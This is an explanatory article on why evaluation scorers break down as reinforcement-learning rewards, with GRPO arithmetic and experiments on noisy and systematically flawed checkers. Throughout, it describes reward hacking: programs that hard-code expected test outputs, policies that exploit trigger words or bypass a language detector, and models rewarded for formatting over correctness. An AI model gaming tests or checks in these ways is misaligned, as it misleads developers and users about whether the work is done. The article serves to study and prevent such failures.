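# Why evaluation scorers fail when they are used as training rewards

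## From evaluation score to training reward

A scorer is any procedure that turns an AI system's output into a score. It may be a set of tests run on a program, a script that compares an answer with an answer key, or a second language model that grades an essay. Papers also call scorers "verifiers" or "graders". Researchers first built scorers for evaluation, which measures how well different AI systems do the same tasks. Developers now also use them widely as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A scorer that works tolerably well for evaluation can still fail as a training reward.

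### One task in two roles

In a small example programming task, the instruction is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Three unit tests determine whether an attempt passes. Each test calls the function on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. The function must return 2 for [1, 2, 3], 7 for [10, 4, 7], and 5 for [5, 9].

Suppose a researcher uses this task to compare two models and gives each 100 attempts. The first model writes a correct program 60 times and the second 30 times. In five other attempts, each model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry. This program fails on the list 3, 3, 1, where it returns 3 instead of 1. But none of the test lists repeats a number, so the program passes all three tests. The models score 65% and 35%. Both scores are five points too high, so the gap between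 them is still correct and the researcher still picks the better model.

Now a developer trains the weaker model on the same task, using the same tests as the reward. The program that mishandles repeated numbers gets the same reward as a correct program. A program that sorts nothing and only stores the three expected answers would also get that reward. Neither model wrote such a program during the comparison, so the comparison didn't show that the tests would accept one. If the policy (the model being trained) writes such a program even once, the reward makes it more likely to do so again.

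### The parts of a task

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, shows the parts of such a task. According to UK AISI's *Tasks*, an evaluation has at least a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each entry in the dataset has an input, which is the instruction to the model, and a target, which is the ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver produces the answer and can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. If the model will run code, the task also specifies a sandbox, an isolated workspace that keeps untrusted programs from doing harm outside it. The scorer then receives the finished attempt and the target and returns a value. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* says the standard conversion turns "correct" into 1.0 and "incorrect" into 0.0, so a model's accuracy is the average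 of these values.

The instruction, the workspace and the scorer make up a task environment. Harbor, an open framework for tasks in which an agent works inside a container, stores each as a file or folder. Harbor's *Task Structure* requires the test script to write its result to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Inspect Harbor's *Inspect AI interface to Harbor tasks* shows how these files map to the parts of an Inspect evaluation. The same files can also be used in training.

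| Part | In Inspect | In a Harbor task | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Input of the sample | instruction.md | Prompt for every attempt |
| Workspace | Sandbox | environment folder | Fresh container for each attempt |
| Scorer | Scorer function | tests/test.sh | Source of the reward |
| Reference solution (optional) | Run by the "Oracle" solver | solution/solve.sh | No role in the attempts; checks that the task is solvable |

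*Harbor RL*, a recipe from the model-training service company Thinking Machines Lab, uses one set of task files for both evaluation and training. The user downloads the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. One script evaluates a model on these tasks, and another trains a model on them. During training, the agent gets a command line inside a container, attempts the task, and receives a reward that depends on the test results. The example configuration makes four attempts per task and takes eight tasks at a time. After a model has been trained on a benchmark's tasks, its score on them is no longer a sound measure of its ability. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a second training library, which runs the Harbor verifier once after each attempt and uses the resulting number as the reward. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* shows the reverse, wrapping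 a reinforcement learning environment as an Inspect evaluation.

Moving from evaluation to training can be a matter of running a different script, but some small scoring decisions have different effects in training. When a language-model grader returns no readable grade, Inspect's built-in grading scorer records the attempt as unscored and leaves it out of the average. The example code in Harbor's *RL* gives a reward of 0 to any attempt that has no verifier result, so a correct attempt whose test script crashed would be treated as wrong in training. Attempts that run out of context raise a similar problem. When Thinking Machines Lab evaluated Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a short context window, 14 of the 89 attempts passed and 44 ended because the conversation had outgrown the window. The results list those 44 errors in a separate column, so readers can discount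 them, but a reward of 0 alone would not distinguish them from other failures.

### Kinds of scorer

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, sorts scorers by what they compare an output with.

Some scorers execute the output. They run a program against unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker, and reward any output that passes. The three tests in the example above are a scorer of this kind. The score depends only on the behaviour that the tests exercise.

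Other scorers compare the output with a reference answer. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists several ways to do this. One checks whether the target appears anywhere in the output, so an answer naming five candidates passes if the right one is among them. Another requires the whole output to match. A third tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, so "1/2" matches "0.5" even though the strings differ.

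For open-ended work that a test or answer key can't grade, developers use a language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. Inspect's scorer fills a template with the question, the answer, the grading criterion and some instructions, sends it to the judge, and searches the reply for a grade. The criterion can be a single sentence or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

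Scorers often mix these methods. In some Harbor tasks, the test script calls a judge. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents operate simulated phone apps. Its scorer checks for exact matches on rigid items such as identifiers, and uses a judge with rubrics for free text such as messages.

Five benchmarks recur in the research on scorers as rewards, and all of them score answers by running code. In SWE-bench, a model must write a patch (a change to the code) that resolves a real GitHub issue from a Python project. The scorer runs the project's tests, including "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail before the repair and should pass after it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Each task in both sets comes with a gold patch, the repair the project adopted, which serves as the reference solution.

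*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python problems, most of them one sentence long. The prompt includes the unit tests (*Dr. Boot*, 2025), so a model can read them before it writes its answer. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a practical task to complete from the command line in a container, and test scripts then check the result. It now runs through Harbor, and Terminal-Bench's *Run* gives instructions for release 4.1.0. In KernelBench, a model must replace ordinary PyTorch code with faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. The scorer compares the new kernel's output with the original code's and then measures the speed-up.

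### The training loop

Older methods of reinforcement learning for language models score each output with a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced that network with a function that checks the output, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An output gets a fixed reward if the function verifies it and 0 otherwise. The method is attractive because the check takes little compute and requires no human labels during training. Many researchers also assumed that it would be hard to game.

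Most current work uses such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One pass of the training loop has four steps.

1. The policy makes a group of G attempts at the same task. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
2. The scorer gives every rollout a reward, here 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an advantage, a number that is positive for rollouts above the group's average and negative for those below it.
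4. The algorithm updates the policy so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For rollout i with reward r<sub>i</sub>, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the G rewards in the group. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average as that estimate and saves the memory and computation.

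Eight rollouts of the example task might consist of two correct programs, one that mishandles repeated numbers, one that holds a table of the expected answers, and four that fail the tests. The first four pass, so they each get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives each passing program an advantage of +1 and each failing program −1. The update therefore favours the table of answers as much as it favours a correct solution.

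A rollout's advantage depends on how the rest of its group scored. If the scorer accepts a share p of the rollouts, the formula reduces to √((1−p)/p) for an accepted rollout and −√(p/(1−p)) for a rejected one. With one acceptance in eight, the accepted rollout gets about +2.65 and the seven others about −0.38 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a bias of the algorithm, because a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Some later variants don't divide by the standard deviation, and some discard groups whose rewards are all equal.

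When the scorer grades only the finished output, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, so it rewards or penalizes a sound line of reasoning and a hard-coded answer in the same program equally. GRPO also limits how far the policy can move, whether the change is good or bad, by clipping the change in each token's probability and subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model.

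*DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder competition set. The rewards came from a learned reward model. Pairing GRPO with programmatic checks became popular later, with DeepSeek-R1.

A scorer can also shape a model without such a loop. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes 5,016 recorded agent attempts that developers kept because each patch passed the tests, and then used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. This selection also exerts optimization pressure, which is how strongly a procedure favours whatever scores highest.

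### Errors, exploits and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong output that the scorer accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. One of the example scorers in Inspect's documentation can make both errors. It extracts the last number from the model's answer to "What is 18 * 7?" and accepts anything within 1% of the target, 126, so 125 counts as correct. It rejects "one hundred and twenty-six" because that answer contains no digits. The code is only meant to teach the interface, but errors in working scorers often have equally ordinary causes.

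Whether a scorer's verdict is an error depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the scorer gives. The false positive rate is the probability that r̃ = 1 when r* = 0, and the false negative rate is the probability that r̃ = 0 when r* = 1. If the designer wants valid reasoning and the scorer checks only the final answer, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

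Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the two rates in the same way in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A false positive rate of 5% means that the scorer accepts 5% of the wrong outputs, not that 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose both error rates are 5% and the policy solves a hard task in 2% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and the scorer accepts 19 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong attempts, so nearly three quarters of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

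Errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors occur regardless of the task or output, while systematic errors recur whenever the task or output has a particular property, such as a certain format or keyword.

An exploit is an output or action that earns the score without doing the task, and reward hacking is earning reward through exploits. A hackable task is one whose scorer accepts at least one known exploit. Rajan uses a stricter definition that a computer can check, under which a patch is an exploit if the tests accept it but it behaves differently from the gold patch. Neither definition refers to intent, so the table of answers in the example is an exploit whether the policy produced it by deliberate reasoning or by chance.

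### What measurement needs and what a reward needs

For measurement, a scorer can tolerate a good deal of error. Let p be the true share of tasks that a system solves, and write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the false positive and false negative rates. The expected score is

$$s = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$$

If a scorer has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, a system that truly solves 30% of the tasks scores 41%, and one that solves 60% scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, but the ranking stays the same. This holds whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100% and are the same for both systems. The second condition is more likely to fail, since a scorer that penalises one model's habitual formatting can reverse the ranking.

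Developers test a scorer by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a fixed set of outputs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this with 450 hand-labelled attempts. Its scorer agreed with the human labels in 98% of cases, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successes, compared with 72% and 53% for a judge used alone. The paper describes the benchmark as directly usable for RLVR. These figures are strong evidence that the scorer works for evaluation, but weaker evidence that it will work as a reward, because they describe only those 450 attempts. A policy trained against the scorer will produce new attempts, selected by the scorer's own verdicts.

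A low error rate on a sample is not enough to show that a scorer adequate for measurement will also work as a reward. Experiments with flawed scorers have had very different results. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training on MBPP's original tests, which accept many wrong programs, lowered scores on held-out problems by less than 1.5 points compared with training on stricter tests. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded outputs containing the word "python", and the trained policy ended at 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with a clean checker.

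## Why optimization changes the effect of scorer errors

Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a benchmark. The scorer accepts all its correct answers and also 5% of its wrong ones, so the benchmark score is 24%. The four extra points do little harm when a researcher only wants to compare models. But about 17% of the accepted answers (4 of every 24) are wrong, which matters when the answers are used. Optimization always uses them, either by keeping the accepted answers or by training a model to produce more like them.

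### Selecting among many samples

The simplest kind of optimization is resampling, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer draws answers to a task until the scorer accepts one, and keeps only that answer. Drawing more answers gets an accepted answer for more tasks, but it doesn't make those answers more likely to be correct. If every task is equally hard for the model, 17% of the accepted answers are wrong no matter how many the developer draws.

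Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes resampling riskier. On a task that the model can't solve at all, every accepted answer is wrong, but each sample still has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 100 samples passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. Suppose the model solves a quarter of the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest, so its average is still 20%. With one sample per task, the score is still 24% and 17% of the accepted answers are still wrong. With up to 100 samples per task, the scorer accepts an answer on nearly every task, and 75% of those answers are wrong.

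Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem on MBPP and on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. Both benchmarks have extended versions with many more tests. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the scorer and counted an accepted program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests. Models with lower single-sample accuracy had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests. Most of this difference came from tasks with poor tests.

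Resampling therefore can't raise a weak model's accuracy above the share of its accepted programs that are correct, even with unlimited samples. If a stronger model gets more than that share right on its first attempt, the weaker model can't match it by resampling. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited samples was still less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

When a developer samples programs until the scorer accepts one, each rejection suggests that the task is hard, so later acceptances deserve less trust. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The language model solves easy tasks (58% of the total) 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time, and the scorer accepts a quarter of the wrong programs. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the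 third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if samples are free.

Experiments by Stroebl and colleagues showed the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With larger penalties, the best choice was sometimes not to attempt the task. The error share rose steeply with the number of samples for some models and gradually for others, and they found no clear reason for the difference.

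Fine-tuning a model only on attempts that passed the tests also trains it on the false positives. Stroebl and colleagues expect that weak models paired with imperfect scorers will produce datasets too flawed to train competitive reasoning models, though they didn't test this.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models optimized against a learned reward model, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the optimized reward model kept rising. A pass-or-fail scorer gives only two possible scores, but a policy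 trained on it can still learn to produce more of the wrong answers that pass.

### How GRPO weights a rare exploit

Training goes further than selection because every accepted answer changes the model that produces the next ones. How much it changes the model depends on the rest of the group. A single accepted rollout in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, as calculated earlier. If the scorer accepts seven out of eight, the GRPO formula gives each of the seven

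$$\sqrt{\frac{1-7/8}{7/8}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7}} \approx +0.38$$

and the single rejected rollout gets −2.65.

Suppose the policy never solves a hard programming task, but one of its eight rollouts passes the tests by storing the expected answers. That rollout gets a weight of +2.65. On an easy task that the policy solves seven times out of eight, each correct program gets only +0.38, so the exploit receives seven times the weight of a correct solution. A rare correct solution to the hard task would also get +2.65, which is why the algorithm is good at building on lucky successes, but it can't distinguish them from exploits.

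These figures are for a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the group size, 8. Code that divides by 7 instead gives +2.47 and +0.35, and variants that skip the division by the standard deviation give +0.875 and +0.125. The ratio is seven to one in every case.

An exploit doesn't need to be common for this to happen. If 1% of the policy's rollouts on the unsolved task contain one, about 8% of groups of eight will include at least one such rollout. Within each of the other groups, all rewards are equal, so everything the policy learns from this task comes from groups that contain the exploit. Clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model make each step smaller, but they don't make the exploit's advantage negative.

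### Random errors and the Youden index

A policy can learn from a scorer that makes many mistakes. In the earlier example of a hard task, nearly three quarters of the rewarded attempts were wrong. But the scorer rewarded 95% of correct attempts and only 5% of wrong ones, so correct attempts still had a much higher advantage on average.

The GRPO formula gives the size of this difference. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct outputs that the scorer accepts, and FPR is the false positive rate. If μ is the average reward and σ its standard deviation, a correct rollout has an average advantage of (TPR − μ)/σ, and a wrong one has (FPR − μ)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first removes μ:

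$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

J = TPR − FPR is the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. It equals 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. In an evaluation, scorer errors multiply the gap between two systems by this same factor.

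Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this difference to describe a whole training run. Let w be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model, w changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Every factor on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear. If J is negative, they dominate and the policy collapses. If J is 0, training has no systematic effect. The equation also implies a result the researchers call "rate, not fate", which is that errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as J stays positive.

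The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with about 10,000 Python problems. They used hidden and public tests to judge whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random before using them as rewards. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on its first attempt.

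| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As the theory predicts, training switched from improving the model to harming it around J = 0. A scorer that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, while one with J only slightly below zero almost destroyed its performance. J alone may not explain the size of that collapse, because a model can write longer answers as it gets worse, and the training software gave 0 to any answer over the length limit.

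The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker. All the runs with a positive J were improving, but the noisier ones were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula suggests one reason for this, which is that when a scorer accepts no wrong answers and few correct ones, rewards are rare, so σ is small and each reward has a larger effect. But the theory also predicts that a scorer without false negatives should bring faster progress late in training, and in these runs it did worse.

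Rad and colleagues ran these experiments without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. According to their equations, when there is such a penalty, random errors reduce final accuracy as well as slowing learning. This is because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the reference model.

In other experiments, policies also tolerated a good deal of random error, though the amount varied. Gupta and Joshi report a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. When rewards were flipped on half the questions, J was 0 and the policy learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on only 30%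 of the questions, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with noise in the rewards of its rollout groups. At noise rates up to 20%, the average reward on validation problems late in training was within one percentage point of the run without added noise, and at 30% it was within about two. The confidence intervals include larger losses, and the researchers don't claim a general threshold. They also show that clipping limits any argument that errors simply scale the update.

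A developer who knows the error rates can remove the average effect of random errors by rescaling the reward. A correct output earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so subtracting ρ⁺ from each reward and dividing by J restores these averages to 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues base one of their two corrections on this idea. The other adjusts the policy update, needs only the false negative rate, and was more stable under heavy noise. The researchers also estimate the false negative rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second check.

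All these results assume that the errors are random. An experiment can guarantee this by flipping verdicts at random, but few real scorers make random errors. A mathematics checker that can't parse one way of writing a fraction will reject every answer written that way. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of such checkers, points out that corrections take error rates as inputs, while the effect of a systematic error depends on which outputs it affects.

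### Errors that the policy can trigger

A small change to the hard-task example shows why the assumption matters. In that example, 20 of 1,000 attempts were correct and 49 were wrong but accepted. If the errors are random, the 49 have nothing in common and the policy can't learn to produce more of them. Now suppose all 49 exploit the scorer by storing the expected answers, and the scorer accepts such programs every time. The false positive rate is still 5% and J is still 0.9. But the exploit is always rewarded, while a correct program is rewarded 95% of the time, and the policy already produces the exploit more than twice as often as a correct program. As the exploit spreads among the wrong answers, the false positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −0.05.

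*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in a controlled setting. It is the source of the arithmetic experiment with the word "python" that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so the researchers could reward the policy with a deliberately flawed scorer and track its true pass rate with a perfect one.

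Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts on each of 64 new questions per step. They chose a difficulty at which the models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a clean scorer. They then introduced one type of error at a time. Some scorers flipped verdicts at random, and some rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark. Others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, or any output that contained a chosen word.

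| Error in the scorer | Effect on training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal learning | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
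| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A delay means that the policy learns more slowly but ends near the result it would reach with an error-free scorer. Random errors had this effect in most runs, although OLMo ended at about 80% when the scorer rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever the scorer rejected. In an extreme case, the scorer rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and its answers began to pass.

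In a plateau, the true pass rate rises, then levels off below the clean result. With the scorer that accepted nearby answers, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the advantages fell to zero and training no longer favored exactly correct sums.

In a collapse, the true pass rate falls, and in these runs it ended far below its starting point. The two trigger words show how this differs from a plateau. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" started its answer with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output. It couldn't run the code, so the number was usually wrong, but the reward reinforced the code and the made-up output along with the word.

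The theory for random errors doesn't cover this collapse. The "python" scorer accepted every correct answer, so its true positive rate was always 100% and J could never drop below zero. If J alone determined the outcome, the policy would at worst have stopped improving.

The results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic task, with errors the researchers designed. A real scorer may have several faults at once, and these can interact. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", and gave the rule precedence, Qwen answered in Chinese, rarely produced the trigger, and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

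### Which triggers do damage

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how each trigger relates to correct work. For a trigger t, they collected the set S<sub>t</sub> of outputs that contain it, computed each output's advantage A* with the perfect scorer, and took the average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

The paper's "conditional advantage" is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The paper also measured how often the trigger appears before training starts.

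They estimated both from 10,240 outputs of the untrained OLMo model and chose about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. They then trained one policy per phrase, with a scorer that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the range of results.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
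| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering the question. Its pass rate collapsed. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common. Correct answers without the phrase also earned rewards, and as the policy learned to produce them, the phrase became rarer and did no lasting harm. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage appear naturally in correct working. They spread along with the correct answers until every output contained the trigger, and learning then plateaued.

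Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in accuracy in these results follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product correctly identifies the worst case, a common trigger that goes with wrong answers, but it doesn't rank the other phrases by harm. For the four phrases in the table, in order, the products are about −0.017, −0.008, +0.033 and +0.011. The second phrase has a negative product but did almost no harm, while the two with positive products lowered accuracy by 20 points or more compared with clean training. Egashira and colleagues treat the two quantities as separate factors, which fits the data better. Frequency matters most when the trigger goes with wrong answers, because a rare trigger of that kind can disappear before the policy exploits it.

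Both factors depend on the policy as well as the scorer. The "python" scorer ruined two models but did no damage when training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, because that model never wrote the word. Auditing a scorer on one model's outputs may therefore reveal little about what will happen when the scorer is used to train a different model.

The initial error rate also doesn't reliably predict the results of training. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing them on only one side of the correct value. This scorer initially made fewer errors than the two-sided one, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

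The effect on training also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the scorer accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen policy began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word, and training was close to normal. An exploit that often fails may earn too little reward to compete with correct work.

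Using a perfect scorer on one step in ten was enough to undo most of a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the trigger usually remained. The policies learned to include it in correct answers, so the flawed scorer accepted everything and the policies learned only from the steps with the perfect scorer.

### An accurate scorer can be a poor reward

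If the harm from scorer errors depends on which outputs a policy can learn to produce, the scorer that agrees best with a human reader may not be the best one to train on. A small experiment posted on an online forum may be an example. It compared three ways of extracting a model's final answer to GSM8K problems. One method took the last number in the output, another looked for the correct answer anywhere in the output, and the third accepted only a number inside a specified tag.

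On 500 outputs from the untrained model, the last-number method was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.94. The search-anywhere method scored 0.81 and the tag method 0.47. F1 combines the share of a method's acceptances that are right with the share of correct answers it accepts. The labels came from a language-model judge that had agreed with a human on 48 of 50 outputs.

The author then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each method as the reward and tested the copies on 50 new problems. The untrained model solved 46%, as did the copy trained with the search anywhere. The copy trained with the tag method solved 48%, and the copy trained with the last-number method, the most accurate of the three, solved 32%.

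This is weak evidence. Each method had one training run on 100 problems, and the 14-point drop amounts to seven test problems. The test used the model's most likely answer, while training sampled answers at random. When the test also sampled at random, the order changed. The search-anywhere method scored 34%, the last-number method 33% and the tag method 28%, all above the untrained model's 27%. The most accurate method wasn't the best reward under either test, but a repeat with another random seed could change that. The wrong answers from the copy trained with the last-number method were mostly ordinary arithmetic slips, with no visible exploit, so chance is a plausible explanation.

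The problem is clearer with the tag method, which rejects correct answers that lack a required tag. During training, accuracy measured by this method rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of outputs with the tag rose from 42% to 89%. Much of the apparent gain in mathematical ability probably came from the model learning to write the tag.

A developer who sees only the rewards can't separate these two kinds of progress. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this difficulty mathematically for false positives, where the scorer accepts wrong answers. It derives conditions under which the reward from a fixed scorer rises while correctness falls. It also shows that what a developer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect these errors or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers.

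They propose auditing some of the outputs, to get information about correctness from outside the scorer, and using the results to add a correction to the policy update. The correction makes errors that the scorer accepts less likely and correct answers more likely, if it outweighs the effect of the scorer rewarding those errors. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing only part of the outputs was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correctness.

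## Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they include. In the earlier task of finding the second-largest number, adding a fourth test with a repeated number would reject the program that mishandles repeats, but it wouldn't reject a program that stores the answers to all four tests instead of three. Any finite suite accepts some wrong programs, so what matters in practice is how often models write them.

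### More tests for the same problems

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether programs that pass unit tests are correct. It applied a tool called EvalPlus to HumanEval, whose 164 problems had 9.6 tests each on average. One problem asks for the unique elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that finds the common elements, sorts them, and then converts the sorted list to a set. Python sets don't keep their elements in order, so the last step can undo the sorting. The program passed HumanEval's own tests because the elements happened to come out in order, but it failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

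EvalPlus finds such inputs in two stages. It first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem. A program then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. For 83 of the problems, the researchers specified which inputs are valid so that the tool could discard the rest. A model's program passes only if its output matches the reference solution's on every input. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average.

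GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% under the new tests, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The order of some models also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, had trailed ChatGPT with 71.3% but fell only to 67.1%, which put it ahead. The two models switched places because the original tests had accepted a larger share of ChatGPT's wrong programs than of Phind-CodeLlama's.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues looked for small sets of tests that would catch nearly as many wrong programs as the full 764. When they added about two tests per problem, chosen so that every branch of the reference solution ran, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. When they added about four, chosen because they had caught wrong programs from other models, its score fell to 78.7%, close to its score on the full set. Different models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so past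 failures are a good guide to which tests are missing.

Comparing a program with a reference solution works only if the reference is right. In HumanEval, 18 of the 164 reference solutions had defects, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999. The researchers rewrote and retested all of them. EvalPlus later did the same for MBPP, and much of the research on weak tests as rewards relies on EvalPlus's extra tests.

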